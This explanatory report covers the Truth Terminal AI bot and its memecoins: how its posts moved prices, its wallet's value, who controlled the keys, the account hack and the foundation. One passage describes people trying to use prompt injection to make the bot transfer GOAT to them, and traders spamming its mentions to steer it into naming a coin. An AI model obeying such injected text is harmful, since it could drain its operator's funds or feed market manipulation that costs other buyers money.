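The best evidence that the bot could move a price comes from a much smaller coin. On 23 October Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, asked the bot on X whether it wanted a wallet it controlled itself. The bot replied that he should first tell everyone about Russell, and asked what species Russell was. Russell is Armstrong's dog, and a memecoin called RUSSELL already existed. Hoang (2024), in *Base Meme Coin Surges 600% After "Terminal of Truths" Mention*, reports that the coin's market capitalisation briefly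 passed $10 million after the reply, then fell back to $1.9 million within a few hours.

RUSSELL's price rose after the bot asked a question about a dog. The bot did not mention or endorse any coin. At least one retelling says it endorsed RUSSELL on 21 October and raised the price by 30%, but the date is wrong and the rise was far larger.

The jump came within minutes of the post, so it's hard to attribute to a general boom. But Ayrey confirmed that the bot had picked up the word from people spamming its mentions. Some traders did suspiciously well. CoinDesk's *Crypto Traders Apparently Spam Truth Terminal Into Pumping Coin Associated With Brian* (2024) cites an X user's timeline in which one address bought 92 seconds before the bot's reply and sold 92 seconds after it. Arkham's *Did Someone Bot an AI Bot?* (2024) describes what seems to be a second address, which bought $7,500 worth two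 minutes before the reply and made about $20,000 over the next two hours.

Spamming explains how the word got into the reply, but not how anyone knew when the reply was coming. Armstrong's question may have been the signal, since anyone flooding the bot with his dog's name had an obvious reason to buy as soon as he asked it. Or somebody may have been able to see the bot's posts before they went out. Neither CoinDesk nor Arkham identifies the owners of the addresses. Arkham did find that the trader it examined had bought RUSSELL a week earlier and sold at a small loss, which looks more like habitual gambling than acting on a single tip.

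Armstrong's involvement also makes the result harder to interpret. The post was a reply to the head of one of the largest crypto exchanges, about his own dog, and the coin ran on Base, a blockchain his company had developed. The same words addressed to someone obscure might have had no effect.

#### The typo

Three days earlier, on 20 October, the bot had misspelled "groups" as "grouops" in a post about meditating monks. The post didn't mention GOAT, but traders decided that an AI wouldn't make a typo, so a human must be writing the posts. GOAT fell by nearly 60%, to $0.21, before recovering to $0.39. Ayrey explained that the model's spelling gets worse the longer it reads Twitter, because it starts to imitate what it has read.

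Some of that fall may have been ordinary selling after a peak. But dozens of people said publicly that the typo bothered them, which is more evidence than we usually have for why a price moved. They had bought the token because they believed a machine wrote the posts, and a post that damaged this belief moved the price more in a day than most promotion could. Traders were betting on the bot itself, so they treated anything it posted as news rather than as an argument to buy or sell.

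#### Other AI coins

Lazar mentions an earlier coin that somebody launched in honour of Fi, another AI account on X, but it didn't take off. He is the only source for this, and he doesn't give the coin's name or price or say whether Fi endorsed it. The comparison shows that having an AI account as a mascot isn't enough to make a coin succeed. It shows little else, because Fi differed from Truth Terminal in too many ways, having had neither a public gift from Marc Andreessen nor three months of posting about a religion.

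However, traders were willing to pay for a coin with an AI story more than a year before GOAT, even without an AI account promoting it. An artist in Australia made a coin called Turbo in 2023 by following advice from GPT-4, and it reached a market capitalisation of $77 million, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2023) reported in *This artist just made a memecoin that skyrocketed to a $77 million*.

Lazar also thinks GOAT's rise came partly from the interaction between Fi, Truth Terminal and swarms of bots on X that spot popular memes and advertise coins based on them. That's plausible, but he has no data on how many of the posts or purchases were automated. Marino and colleagues studied automated trading, which is different from advertising, and found that coins dominated by it were less likely to graduate once past the middle of the launch curve. That suggests bots can make a coin look busy without bringing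 in much lasting money.

#### One winner out of millions

A single success, picked out because it was a success, is weak evidence that an endorsement caused it. Suppose a hundred popular accounts each endorse a coin, the endorsements have no effect, and one coin in a hundred takes off anyway. On average, one account will seem to have made its coin succeed, and journalists will write only about that account.

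The number of coins launched makes this a serious problem. Mancino found that users created as many as 69,046 tokens on pump.fun in one day in late 2024, and that fewer than 2% graduated. Marino and colleagues counted 4,338 graduates out of 655,770 tokens in September 2025. With that many attempts, a few enormous winners are likely whatever anyone posts, and each will have some distinctive feature that looks like the cause afterwards. The market was also growing quickly. Mancino reports that pump.fun's daily users rose from about 60,000 in early October 2024 to a peak of 260,000 in November.

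By the time of the endorsement, though, GOAT was worth about 26 times as much as a coin needs to graduate, so it's fair to compare it only with other coins that reached $1.8 million within a few hours of launch. There's no published count of how many of those went on to $300 million.

The coins connected with the bot are a better guide, and most of them failed. Of the thousands made in its honour, Pirate Wires names only one other big success, Fartcoin, whose name also came from the bot's posts. The same person's Gospodin coin was a minor one. A connection with Truth Terminal clearly didn't guarantee success, but the bot never mentioned most of these coins, so their failure doesn't show what effect a mention had.

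A researcher could test that, because the ledger records every trade and X records the time of every post. They could list all the coins the bot ever mentioned, then compare their prices in the minutes before and after each mention with those of coins that people pitched to it and it ignored. Until someone does, the reasonable reading is that by late October a mention from the bot could raise a small coin's price several-fold for an hour or two, because traders were watching the account and expected each other to buy. The bot's endorsement probably helped GOAT in its first days as well. GOAT's price alone can't show how much of the $300 million came from that endorsement and how much from Andreessen, the misread posts and luck.

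## How much was the fortune worth?

On paper, the tokens in Truth Terminal's Solana wallet were worth about $656,000 in mid-October 2024, more than $9 million by 24 October, and either $50 million or $66 million at their peak in early 2025. After the first two weeks, GOAT was a small part of the total. The 1.93 million GOAT that strangers gave the bot were never worth more than about $2.6 million, and most of the later fortune was in Fartcoin, another gifted memecoin. By the autumn of 2026, the GOAT was worth less than $40,000.

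Selling the tokens would have brought in less than their paper value. The difference was probably modest for GOAT but enormous for some of the other tokens.

### The bot's GOAT

Together, the bot's 1.93 million GOAT and Ayrey's 1.25 million were about 0.3% of the supply, so neither was a large holder of the coin. Blockworks found that the ten largest holders had 10.1% of the supply, or about 101 million tokens.

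Walen (2026), in *Goatseus Maximus 1-Day Volume Reaches $3.04 Million (GOAT)*, gives the total supply as 999,978,770 tokens, close enough to a billion to make the reported valuations easy to check. Every $100 million of market capitalisation adds $193,000 to the value of the bot's GOAT. This is consistent with a viral post from mid-October, quoted by Steve Newman on his blog amistrongeryet, which put the coin at $150 million and the bot's GOAT at about $300,000. Arkham's figure from around the same time was higher, at $635,000, because the price had more than doubled, to 33 cents.

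Lazar dates the bot's first million to 20 October, when GOAT reached $0.52 and the bot's 1.93 million tokens were worth just over $1 million. The bot probably remained a millionaire for less than a day. The misspelt post about monks went out on the same date, and at the bottom of the crash that followed, the bot's GOAT was worth about $405,000.

The Block's *AI memecoins endorsed by the Truth Terminal chatbot see double-digit price drop* reports instead that the bot became a millionaire when its Fartcoin surged on a Friday, apparently 18 October. Both accounts can be right, because Lazar counted only the GOAT, and a wallet that already held about $650,000 of tokens could have passed $1 million two days earlier without much Fartcoin.

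GOAT then reached a high of nearly 88 cents on 24 October, according to Unchained, and a record $1.36 on 17 November, according to the price-tracking site CoinMarketCap's page *Goatseus Maximus price*. At the record price, the whole supply was worth $1.36 billion. In mid-December the coin was at roughly 76 cents, judging by Squiffs's *Fartcoin is the Latest Truth Terminal Memecoin to Soar*, which put Fartcoin's total value at $725 million, 5% below GOAT's.

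After that, GOAT mostly declined. The financial data site MarketBeat listed it at $78.5 million in September 2025, and Walen put it at $19.5 million a year later. The lowest recent figure is $14.1 million, from the *Goatseus Maximus* page on CoinGecko, another price tracker. The page is undated, but it shows a 28% fall over 30 days, which fits late October 2026 if the fall began from Walen's figure.

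The table shows the value of the two original holdings at these prices, assuming that neither the bot's wallet nor Ayrey bought, sold or received any GOAT after October 2024. That assumption is unlikely to be exactly true, so the later rows show what the original gifts would be worth, not necessarily what the wallets hold.

| Date | GOAT price | Bot's 1.93 million | Ayrey's 1.25 million | Source of price |
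|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–16 Oct 2024 | $0.33 | $635,000 | $410,000 | Arkham |
| 20 Oct 2024, high | $0.52 | $1.0 million | $650,000 | Lazar |
| 20 Oct 2024, after the typo | $0.21 | $405,000 | $260,000 | The Defiant |
| 24 Oct 2024 | $0.70 | $1.35 million | $875,000 | Unchained |
| 17 Nov 2024, record | $1.36 | $2.6 million | $1.7 million | CoinMarketCap |
| Mid-Dec 2024 | about $0.76 | $1.5 million | $950,000 | Squiffs |
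| 4 Sept 2025 | $0.079 | $152,000 | $98,000 | MarketBeat |
| 25 Sept 2026 | $0.0195 | $37,600 | $24,400 | Walen |
| Late Oct 2026 (probably) | $0.0141 | $27,300 | $17,700 | CoinGecko |

By September 2026, then, the bot's GOAT was back to almost exactly what it would have been worth in the coin's first rally.

The prices on Walen's page imply that one bitcoin cost about $85,000 on 25 September 2026. At that price, the roughly 0.86 bitcoin that Andreessen sent would have been worth about $73,000 if nobody had spent it, nearly twice the value of the GOAT.

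### The other tokens

In mid-October, Arkham valued the wallet at $656,000. About 97% of that was GOAT, and everything else came to about $21,000. Nine days later, Unchained reported that the wallet held about $1.4 million in GOAT and $8 million in other tokens, including SCOOP, Fartcoin and QUEEF, based on figures from the wallet-tracking service Sonar Watch. Although GOAT had doubled in price, it was now only 15% of the total.

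SCOOP, the coin based on a Backrooms transcript, was the bot's largest holding at that point because the bot owned half the supply. Blockworks valued the bot's SCOOP at over $7 million one morning and $4.4 million later the same day. That paper loss of about $2.6 million in a few hours was nearly twice the value of all the bot's GOAT.

Fartcoin mattered more in the end. According to Squiffs, early buyers had sent part of the supply to the bot's wallet, as GOAT's buyers had done. In December the price rose sharply, and the coin's market capitalisation passed $1 billion. Fortune (2024) noted that Dogecoin, the best-known memecoin, took eight years to reach that value. *Truth Terminal's Fartcoin Soars 62,400%, Hits $25M Holdings*, an article on the crypto news site CoinGape, valued the bot's stake at $25 million, up from $40,000. The $40,000 was the value of the coins the bot had been given,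 although the article calls it an investment.

With GOAT at 76 cents, the bot's Fartcoin was worth about 17 times as much as its GOAT. The two coins had almost the same market capitalisation that month, but the bot owned a much larger share of Fartcoin.

Figures from the crypto data site CryptoRank allow an estimate of that share. It reports that 15 million Fartcoin left the wallet in a deal in January 2025, and that the Fartcoin still there on 23 January were worth $7.41 million at $1.45 each, which works out to about 5.1 million coins. (CryptoRank prints more than 5.1 billion, but only a billion Fartcoin exist.) So the bot had about 20 million Fartcoin before the deal, or 2% of the supply, compared with 0.19% of the supply of GOAT.

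CoinGape's numbers don't quite match CryptoRank's figure. CoinGape put the stake at $25 million and Fartcoin's market capitalisation at $873 million, which implies a stake of 29 million tokens. But the same article says that Fartcoin had dropped 22% in the previous day. If the $25 million dates from before the drop, the stake would be about 22 million tokens, which is close enough to CryptoRank's figure given how fast the price was moving.

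### Fifty million or sixty-six?

Walker gives two peak values in the same article. He writes that the bot's crypto wallet was worth about $50 million "at its peak in 2025", and elsewhere that the AI's crypto holdings passed $66 million at their peak in early 2025. He doesn't explain the difference. The conversions into pounds suggest that somebody changed a number, because he gives $66 million as about £45 million, but at the rate he uses for the $50 million figure, £45 million is $61 million.

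The wallet's Fartcoin alone could account for Walker's lower peak. Fartcoin reached its record price in January 2025, at $2.48 according to *What Is Fartcoin?*, Rabbit's guide on the trading site DEXTools. If the wallet still held all 20 million of its tokens that day, they were worth just under $50 million.

The $66 million might then be the value of everything, with about $16 million in other tokens. The original GOAT can have been very little of that $16 million, since it was worth only $2.6 million even at its record two months earlier. SCOOP and the hundreds of smaller coins would have to make up most of it. That's possible, since the wallet held about $8 million of non-GOAT tokens in October, though part of that was Fartcoin. The $66 million may also cover more than one wallet. CryptoRank refers to the bot's "wallets", and Walker says people sent memecoins to Ayrey's wallets as well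 as the bot's.

These figures are all guesses based on prices and rounded balances. The Solana ledger records what each wallet held on each day. Anyone could use it to calculate the total for January 2025, but they would need a daily price for more than 300 tokens, many of which hardly traded. Two careful people could easily reach totals $16 million apart just by disagreeing about whether to count a coin whose last buyer had spent a few dollars.

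The peak was also brief. On 23 January, with Fartcoin at $1.45, the original 20 million tokens would have been worth $29 million. The fall in price alone had erased about $20 million of paper wealth within the month.

There doesn't seem to be a published 2026 total for the wallets. The original GOAT is worth roughly $27,000 to $38,000. Rabbit's guide puts Fartcoin 92% below its record, at about 20 cents. If the wallet kept the 5.1 million Fartcoin tokens that CryptoRank saw in January 2025, they would be worth about $1 million, and the bot would still be a millionaire on paper. But the wallet may well no longer hold them, because Ayrey had announced a plan to move all the Fartcoin out. The total also depends on what happened to the proceeds from the tokens his side sold.

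### What a sale would bring

Newman argued against taking such numbers seriously in October 2024, when people took the viral post to mean that a bot had made $150 million. He imagined issuing 150,000,001 "Stevecoins" and getting a friend to buy one for a dollar. The rest would then be worth $150 million on paper, but nobody would pay him that much for them.

Lazar disagreed, at least about the bot's GOAT. On 25 October 2024, he guessed that enough people were trading the coin for the bot to sell its holding for "a good chunk" of its value without moving the price.

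Which of them is right depends on how many tokens the seller has compared with how many the market can absorb. On Solana much of the trading happens in pools. A pool is a program that holds a stock of tokens and a stock of money and trades with anyone who turns up. (The money is usually SOL, but dollars are easier to follow.) Suppose that it holds x tokens and y dollars. It prices trades by the rule that pump.fun uses for new coins, so that x times y stays constant. If you sell it d tokens, its stock of tokens rises to x + d, and its stock of dollars must therefore fall to xy/(x + d). You get the difference, which is

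y·d/(x + d),

ignoring fees. The price before you sold was y/x, so the paper value of your tokens was d·y/x. Dividing the first amount by the second shows that you receive a fraction x/(x + d) of the paper value.

In an invented example, you own 50 million tokens priced at $0.10, worth $5 million on paper, and the pool holds 5 million tokens and $500,000. Selling all your tokens brings you $500,000 × 50/55, or about $455,000, which is 9% of their paper value, and leaves the price below a tenth of a cent. The first 5 million tokens bring in $250,000 and the other 45 million only about $205,000. Someone who sold 100,000 tokens, worth $10,000 on paper, into the same pool before you would get about $9,800.

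By the same formula, getting 90% of the paper value in one sale requires a pool that holds nine times as many tokens as you're selling. For the bot's GOAT, that is about 17 million tokens, or 1.7% of the supply, which is a realistic amount for a pool to hold. For its 20 million Fartcoin, it is 180 million tokens, or 18% of the supply, which is a lot. For SCOOP, it is four and a half times as many tokens as exist.

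So Newman's illustration fits SCOOP very well. Even if every SCOOP token the bot didn't own had been in a single pool, selling the bot's half would have brought in only $3.5 million of its $7 million paper value. With a more likely 5% of the supply in the pool, the sale would have brought in about $640,000.

Lazar's guess holds up fairly well for GOAT, even on figures from long after the boom. The price tracker DexPaprika shows about $578,000 of liquidity across all of GOAT's Solana pools, when the price was $0.013 and the whole supply was worth $13.2 million. Liquidity normally counts both sides of a pool, so about half of this would be GOAT and half the tokens it trades against. Treated as one pool, they hold about 22 million GOAT and $289,000. Selling the bot's 1.93 million tokens into that pool would bring around $23,400, against a paper value of $25,500. The sale would actually bring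 somewhat less, because there are about twenty pools and several of them pair GOAT with another memecoin. But the bot's operator could also use ordinary exchanges, or sell slowly and let new buyers arrive.

The same pools show why Newman was right about the coin as a whole. If every holder tried to sell into them, the holders would together receive less than $289,000, about 2% of the $13.2 million. A small holder can get close to the market price only because the others aren't selling. CoinMarketCap shows a higher ratio of liquidity to market capitalisation than DexPaprika, 7.6% against 4.4%, but the difference doesn't change the conclusion much.

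Total trading volume is a poor guide to how easily GOAT can be sold, because most of it is in perpetual futures, contracts that let people bet on the price without buying the coin. CoinGecko shows about $1.3 million a day of ordinary trading in GOAT and 28 times as much in these futures. The total is more than $37 million a day, although GOAT's entire supply is worth $14 million. The bot's holding is still only about 2% of a day's ordinary trading, so the low volume of ordinary trading isn't a serious obstacle to selling it.

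The weaker part of Lazar's guess is that the bot could sell without moving the price. The formula treats all sellers alike, but traders watched this wallet, and a sale by GOAT's own mascot would have been news. They had already driven the price down nearly 60% over a spelling mistake. In January 2025, after Ayrey announced the Fartcoin deal, CoinGape reported that Fartcoin fell by over 16% in a day while GOAT rose by about as much. According to CryptoRank, the deal was meant to avoid a crash by selling the tokens off the open market to a buyer who would hold them long term. Ayrey's side evidently didn't think the market could absorb 15 million Fartcoin at the going price. At $1.45 each, those tokens were worth nearly $22 million on paper, but what the buyer paid would be better evidence of the fortune's size than any of the peak figures.

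## Who held the keys, who owned the money and what was it spent on?

Ayrey controlled Truth Terminal's wallets at first, and around the end of 2024 he seems to have begun sharing control with a small council he had picked. Legally, the money was most likely his. He planned to transfer it to a non-profit called the Truth Collective, but in late 2026 the project's roadmap still listed the transfer as unfinished.

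Little of the spending is documented. Ayrey's side sold about 15 million Fartcoin privately in January 2025 and used part of the proceeds to buy more GOAT. Press coverage of the sale doesn't account for the rest. Ayrey may have received $1,000 of Andreessen's bitcoin for building an image tool.

### Who could sign

Ayrey confirmed in July 2024 that he had made the bitcoin wallet. DL News reported only that he appeared to have made the Solana wallet too, but he cleared that up on 21 October. He wrote that the bot's wallet "is managed by me", that it would pass to a trust or similar legal entity, and that its holdings would stay as they were until a "transparent governance process" existed. IQ.wiki and ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder* both print this text. It's probably a translation back into English from Chinese, because The Defiant quoted the sentence about who writes the bot's tweets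 in different words. That sentence means the same in both versions, so the translation probably hasn't changed much.

Another of his posts that day, also on IQ.wiki, mentions a "strong pull towards giving TT the ability to transact on the blockchain". He called this the least interesting part of the project. His wording implies that the bot couldn't yet make payments.

Andreessen gave a slightly different account on a podcast. In ChainCatcher's text, he says the bot imagined it had an "exocortex", an outside brain connected to the internet, with a bitcoin wallet inside. It had no wallet, so Ayrey made one and "granted access". If that means the software could send money, it contradicts Ayrey's own post, but it may only mean that the bot could see the address and balance. The podcast text has been translated twice, so it isn't a good source for such a fine distinction.

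### From a wish to a payment

Suppose the bot writes that it wants to buy a server. Ayrey reads this and can ignore it, generate another branch or help. If he helps, he has to find a seller, agree on a price, and enter the seller's address and the amount in the wallet software. The software signs the payment with the private key and sends it to the network. The computers that run the blockchain check the signature and the balance, then add the payment to the ledger.

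The private key is a very large random number, k. The software calculates a public key from it, K = k × G, where G is a fixed point on a particular curve and "multiplying" means adding G to itself k times by a special rule. Calculating K from k takes a fraction of a second, but there is no publicly known practical way to get k from K. The software calculates the signature from k and the exact contents of the payment, so changing the recipient or the amount makes the signature invalid. The network can check the signature using K, without needing k. The check doesn't involve the reason for the payment or whose idea it was.

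According to Lazar, many people tried to get the bot to send them money by prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into the text that a model reads. A stranger might tell the bot to forget its other instructions and send 10,000 GOAT to a certain address. Even if the model obeyed and wrote something like "Sending 10,000 GOAT now", no tokens would move, because nothing connected its text to the private key. In a system that could sign its own payments, the same sentence might empty the wallet. Lazar points out that Truth Terminal could act only through Ayrey, who was presumably harder to fool.

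The bot did have some influence over Ayrey. He told Agnew that the model had persuaded him "through the sheer force of its humor and stickiness" to do things on its behalf. Lazar calls him the agent's agent. A patient stranger might have got the bot to keep asking for something until Ayrey gave in, but Ayrey would have had time to question a request to send GOAT to an unfamiliar address. It was much easier to get the bot to mention a coin, as the RUSSELL traders did, and profit from other traders.

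### The council

By December 2024, Ayrey was no longer describing himself as the sole manager. All Global News, in its reworded copy of the TechCrunch interview, says he had no direct access to the money and that any withdrawal needed approval from both him and a "Truth Terminal council".

Control of the wallets may have changed after October. CoinGape reports that in January 2025 Ayrey listed the steps he had taken since November, including assembling a council and finding the lowest-risk way to assign custody of the tokens. He probably controlled the wallets alone, or with a few staff, until about November. All Global News doesn't mention this earlier period, so its readers could think the council had guarded Andreessen's bitcoin from the start.

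How much the council limits Ayrey depends on how its approval works. In a multisignature wallet, several people hold separate keys, and each payment needs a minimum number of keys, such as three out of five. Ayrey couldn't override the others unless he held enough keys himself. If he only promised to consult the council, he could still make payments alone. All Global News doesn't say which arrangement he chose. Anyone with the wallet's current address could probably find out, because Solana multisignature wallets usually run on programs whose settings are public. But a public list of five keys wouldn't show whether five different people held them.

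All Global News also says that Ayrey had no control over the money from the memecoins. This is an overstatement, because by its own account he could veto any withdrawal, and about a month later he announced that millions of dollars' worth of those coins had been sold.

### The hack of 29 October 2024

Before the council existed, attackers took over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to promote a new coin named after the Infinite Backrooms. Ayrey was on holiday in Thailand, and he told Walker that his chief technology officer and head of security woke him by banging on his hotel room door. Thuo (2024) reported that day, in *Truth Terminal founder's X account hacked to promote 'Infinite Backrooms (IB)' token*, that the coin reached a market capitalisation of $25 million and then fell by 98%. The attackers made about $600,000.

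CryptoNewz's *Scammers Steal $500K via X Account Breaches and Meme Coin Scams* puts their profit at $1.5 million. It refers to fraudulent "coins" in the plural, so its figure may include tokens or wallets that nobody had found on the first day. The more common figure is $600,000, which the guide page *Truth Terminal* on Solana Compass, a site about the Solana blockchain, attributes to The Block.

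Accounts also differ on how the attackers got in. Thuo blames a SIM swap, in which an attacker persuades a phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card in order to receive login codes sent by text. Ayrey told Walker that somebody used fake documents to impersonate him to the company that managed his website domain. Whoever controls a domain can usually read email sent to its addresses, including password resets. Ayrey's version is probably right, because he had a year to find out what happened, while Thuo was writing within hours of the attack, when a SIM swap would have been the obvious guess.

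Andy Ayrey didn't get his account back for three days. In that time the attackers could impersonate him to his followers, but that didn't get them into the crypto wallets or the bot's X account.

The team's response to the hack is better evidence of how much control the bot had than the hack itself, because the attackers never got a wallet key that they could have tested. Walker reports that the bot's assets went into a more secure wallet, and Solana Compass says that Ayrey's team moved them. Moving tokens requires the old wallet's key, so one or more people on the team had that key and could use it on the whole fortune at short notice. Neither account mentions anyone asking the bot. The move was a sensible precaution and didn't break Ayrey's promise of eight days earlier, which concerned the wallet's contents, not where he kept them.

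Some people suspected that Ayrey had staged the hack to make money. Walker writes that a respected independent blockchain investigator, whom he doesn't name, published a report that supported Ayrey and connected the attack to a larger hacking operation. The investigator may well be ZachXBT, a pseudonymous researcher who traces crypto thefts. A CryptoNewz article about ZachXBT's findings on hijacked X accounts mentions the Ayrey hack, but only in a list of similar incidents, and it doesn't attribute any conclusion about Ayrey to him. The report remains unidentified, so this account of it relies on Walker's one-sentence summary.

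Ayrey's finances also make a staged hack unlikely. A few days earlier, his own GOAT had been worth about $875,000 and the bot's wallet more than $9 million. If traders had decided he was a thief, they would have sold GOAT and probably many of the bot's other coins, so he would have been risking the value of both holdings for $600,000.

### Whose money was it?

Having the key to a wallet doesn't make someone the legal owner of what's in it, any more than having the key to a neighbour's house does. But the law still has to identify an owner, and it can't be the bot, because only people and bodies the law treats as persons, such as companies, can own property. A program can't sign a contract, go to court or owe tax. Lazar says that the law currently treats an AI agent as software operated by the person who deploys it.

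Ownership of Andreessen's bitcoin is simpler to establish, because he publicly named both Ayrey and the bot as recipients, and only Ayrey could own anything.

It is harder to say who owned the memecoins. Strangers sent them to an address they thought of as the bot's, but a gift needs a recipient who can own it. The natural conclusion is that the tokens became Ayrey's when he accepted control of them. A lawyer could argue instead that gifts to a non-existent person fail and still belong to the donors, but most of those donors were anonymous and were buying advertising. Another possible argument is that Ayrey held the tokens on trust. In common-law countries, though, a trust normally needs either beneficiaries who can enforce it or a purpose that the law accepts, such as charity. According to All Global News, the bot's aims for the money included reforestation, which sounds charitable, and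 a line of adult novelty items, which does not.

Ayrey's statements are inconsistent about whether the fortune was his. He told Walker that security changes when "you" go from being worth $50,000 to "being worth a couple million or more", which sounds like he was counting the fortune as his own. But in his October post, he treated only his 1.25 million GOAT as his, separate from the bot's wallet. He deserves some credit for making that distinction, because it would have been easy to blur.

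#### What he was responsible for

Protos argues that Ayrey, as the owner, had legal duties concerning the promotion of securities, dealings with people under sanctions, truth in advertising and public disclosure. It refers to "US assets" but doesn't name a particular law or explain why tokens held by someone in New Zealand would count as American. Still, its basic argument is sound, because American rules can apply to somebody abroad who promotes things to Americans, and if a post misled buyers, a regulator would pursue the person who approved it.

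The advertising duty is the most relevant to GOAT. People who promote a product are generally supposed to disclose what they stand to gain, and the bot was praising a coin that both it and its operator held. Ayrey announced his own holding on 21 October, eleven days after the endorsement. In ChainCatcher's text, he says he disclosed it to protect people who had followed the hype without understanding how everything fitted together. He also says he knew too much about the bot's workings to trade fairly, and wouldn't sell until he had published a roadmap, a research paper and an artist's statement. This was a strict rule, since his GOAT may have been worth more than anything else he owned, but it was voluntary and he could drop it at any time.

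#### The tax problem

Lazar writes that Ayrey planned to give the bot legal authority over its wallet, and adds that this presumably wouldn't satisfy the IRS, the American tax agency. New Zealand's Inland Revenue would have been Ayrey's more immediate worry, but the same doubt applies there, since a person can't avoid tax by declaring that his software owns the money.

*Truth Terminal AI agent liquidated FARTCOIN holdings via OTC deal* (Vasileva, 2025), carried by CryptoRank, reports that lawyers were looking for a way to assign the tokens to Truth Terminal without leaving Ayrey with an outsized tax bill based on their paper value. Vasileva puts the portfolio at $43 million across more than 500 tokens in January 2025, with more than $25 million of that in a single gifted token, BORI. She adds that the tokens couldn't readily be sold without killing the projects behind them.

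Suppose a tax office charged a hypothetical 30% on that $43 million. Ayrey would owe $12.9 million in cash. He would have to sell tokens to raise it, which would lower their prices, but the bill would still be based on the old prices. He could end up owing more than the whole collection would sell for. So he had a practical reason to create a separate legal owner quickly, whatever he believed about the rights of AIs.

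### The Truth Collective

According to CoinGape, Ayrey said in January 2025 that he had set up a legal structure to act as the bot's proxy, and that a foundation would hold its wallets and intellectual property. He compared the arrangement to a guardianship or conservatorship and called it a short-term solution. ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN* (2025) summarises the same statement and says the long-term aim is for the bot to become autonomous.

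Walker identifies the foundation as the Truth Collective. He writes that Ayrey set it up in early 2025 and that it would own the wallets, the intellectual property and related digital assets until AIs can own property and even pay taxes. CoinGape and ChainCatcher don't name the foundation, but their descriptions match his. Ayrey wrote in a post that his eventual goal is for "truthy to 'own itself'".

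#### Does it exist?

It's unclear whether the Truth Collective has ever legally owned anything. Ayrey said in January 2025 that he had established a foundation. In October 2025, Walker wrote that the Truth Collective "will be" a non-profit and that Ayrey was still building a foundation around the bot. According to Solana Compass's page as of November 2026, the non-profit was set up in early 2025, but the project's official wiki still lists the "legal container" as in progress and legal personhood for the bot as a long-term goal.

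These statements could all be true. Ayrey might have registered a company or foundation in January 2025 without getting non-profit status for it or transferring the wallets to it. Lawyers can create a legal body in days, but moving hundreds of volatile tokens into it without triggering a huge tax bill could take much longer. The announcement might also have been premature, and the "foundation" mostly an agreement among friends. None of the coverage gives a country of registration, a registration number or a list of directors, any of which would help to settle the question. The wiki's roadmap is the best evidence of the foundation's current status because the project has no obvious reason to understate its progress, though the page may be out of date.

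If the Truth Collective doesn't yet own the tokens, they probably still belong to Ayrey.

#### Who governs it?

Ayrey holds the keys, together with a council of people he chose. CoinGape describes the council as "highly ethical humans" who would serve as the bot's agents, advocates and training data, which presumably means that the model would learn from their conversations and judgements. ChainCatcher also mentions a finance committee, which discussed the wallet with Ayrey in early January 2025. Neither article names the members or explains how they join or leave, or how votes are decided.

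The comparison with conservatorship is therefore generous. A court usually appoints a conservator to manage the affairs of someone who can't, requires reports on the money and can remove a conservator who misuses it. Ayrey picked the council himself, and the bot has no way to complain to a judge. The council's members may be excellent, but outsiders can't tell whether they could stop him from doing something he was determined to do.

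The January sale was the first real test of Ayrey's October promise to leave the holdings alone until there was transparent governance. By then he had the council and the committee, but the governance wasn't very transparent, since the public heard about the sale afterwards and the buyer was anonymous. Ayrey had a good reason to keep quiet beforehand, because the news would have driven the price down before he could sell. But he could have published the members' names and the rules for approving a sale without affecting Fartcoin's price.

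### Where the money went

Press reports often run together four separate pots of money. Only the first two were ever described as the bot's.

| Money | Size | Who could spend it | Documented use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen's bitcoin | $50,000 in July 2024 | Ayrey, later perhaps with the council | $1,000 to Ayrey for an image tool, according to Andreessen |
| Tokens strangers gave the bot | $43 million on paper in January 2025 | Ayrey, later with the council | Private sale of Fartcoin, purchase of GOAT |
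| GOAT strangers gave Ayrey | 1.25 million tokens in October 2024 | Ayrey | Some given to friends and AI researchers |
| Investment in Upward Spiral | $500,000 by December 2024 | Ayrey's lab | No published breakdown |

In the October disclosure, Ayrey mentioned his gifts to friends and researchers. CoinGape reports that in January he also promised to donate his GOAT to Truth Terminal when it became practical, but he gave no date. At that day's price of about 32 cents, 1.25 million GOAT were worth about $395,000.

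#### The Fartcoin sale

ChainCatcher and CoinGape give roughly the same account. In early January 2025, Ayrey and the finance committee discussed how to manage the wallet without disturbing the market. They accepted an anonymous party's offer to buy Fartcoin privately, and the sale went through around midday GMT on 21 January. The buyer had to agree not to resell in a way that would hurt the price. In *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI's Future*, Jakobson quotes the condition as requiring the tokens to be "held responsibly". This seems hard to enforce against an anonymous buyer, though traders could watch the tokens on the ledger.

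Ayrey's statement describes people weighing an offer and accepting it, although several headlines said that the bot itself had dumped its Fartcoin. Vasileva notes that humans control the wallets of all AI agents. It is unclear from the coverage whether anyone consulted the bot.

Amaral (2025), in *FARTCOIN Price Plummets as Terminal of Truths Dumps $25 Million*, gives the only dollar figure for the sale. The $25 million seems to be the number of tokens multiplied by the market price, and is probably not what the buyer paid. Vasileva reports that 15 million tokens left the wallet, which works out to $1.67 each. She gives a price of $1.45 on 23 January, and Amaral reports a 13% fall over the previous day, so the price before the fall was also about $1.67. A buyer who takes that many tokens at once and promises to hold them would normally expect a discount.

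Ayrey said that part of the proceeds went into GOAT. CoinGape reports that around the same time, a large holder swapped 902,374 Fartcoin, worth $1.2 million, for 3.07 million GOAT. Vasileva says many people thought the trader was connected to Truth Terminal, and her estimate of the bot's holdings supports this. She puts them at around 0.5% of the GOAT supply, or 5 million tokens, which equals the original gifts of 1.93 million plus the 3.07 million from the trade.

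The match may be partly luck, because "around 0.5%" could mean 4.5 to 5.5 million. The trader also paid in Fartcoin, while Ayrey talked about spending the proceeds of the sale. But if Ayrey's side made the trade, as seems likely, it shows roughly how much they put into GOAT.

It would also leave most of the money unexplained. Even if the buyer got the Fartcoin at half the market price, about $10 million would remain after the GOAT purchase. ChainCatcher reports that the foundation could now afford to hire a team, give grants and buy equipment such as GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Vasileva says that Ayrey's side might cover running costs and further development by selling the 5.1 million Fartcoin it had kept. Both describe possible uses of the money, and the coverage names no actual grant recipient, salary or chip purchase.

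In ChainCatcher's podcast text, Andreessen says that the bot wanted a server farm in a lush forest where it could live by a stream. Walker reports that in October 2025 the goals on its website included investing in stocks and real estate, planting "a LOT of trees" and buying Marc Andreessen. Walker doesn't report that anyone had bought or planted anything. The only clear purchase was GOAT, which was the use of the money most likely to please the token's other holders.

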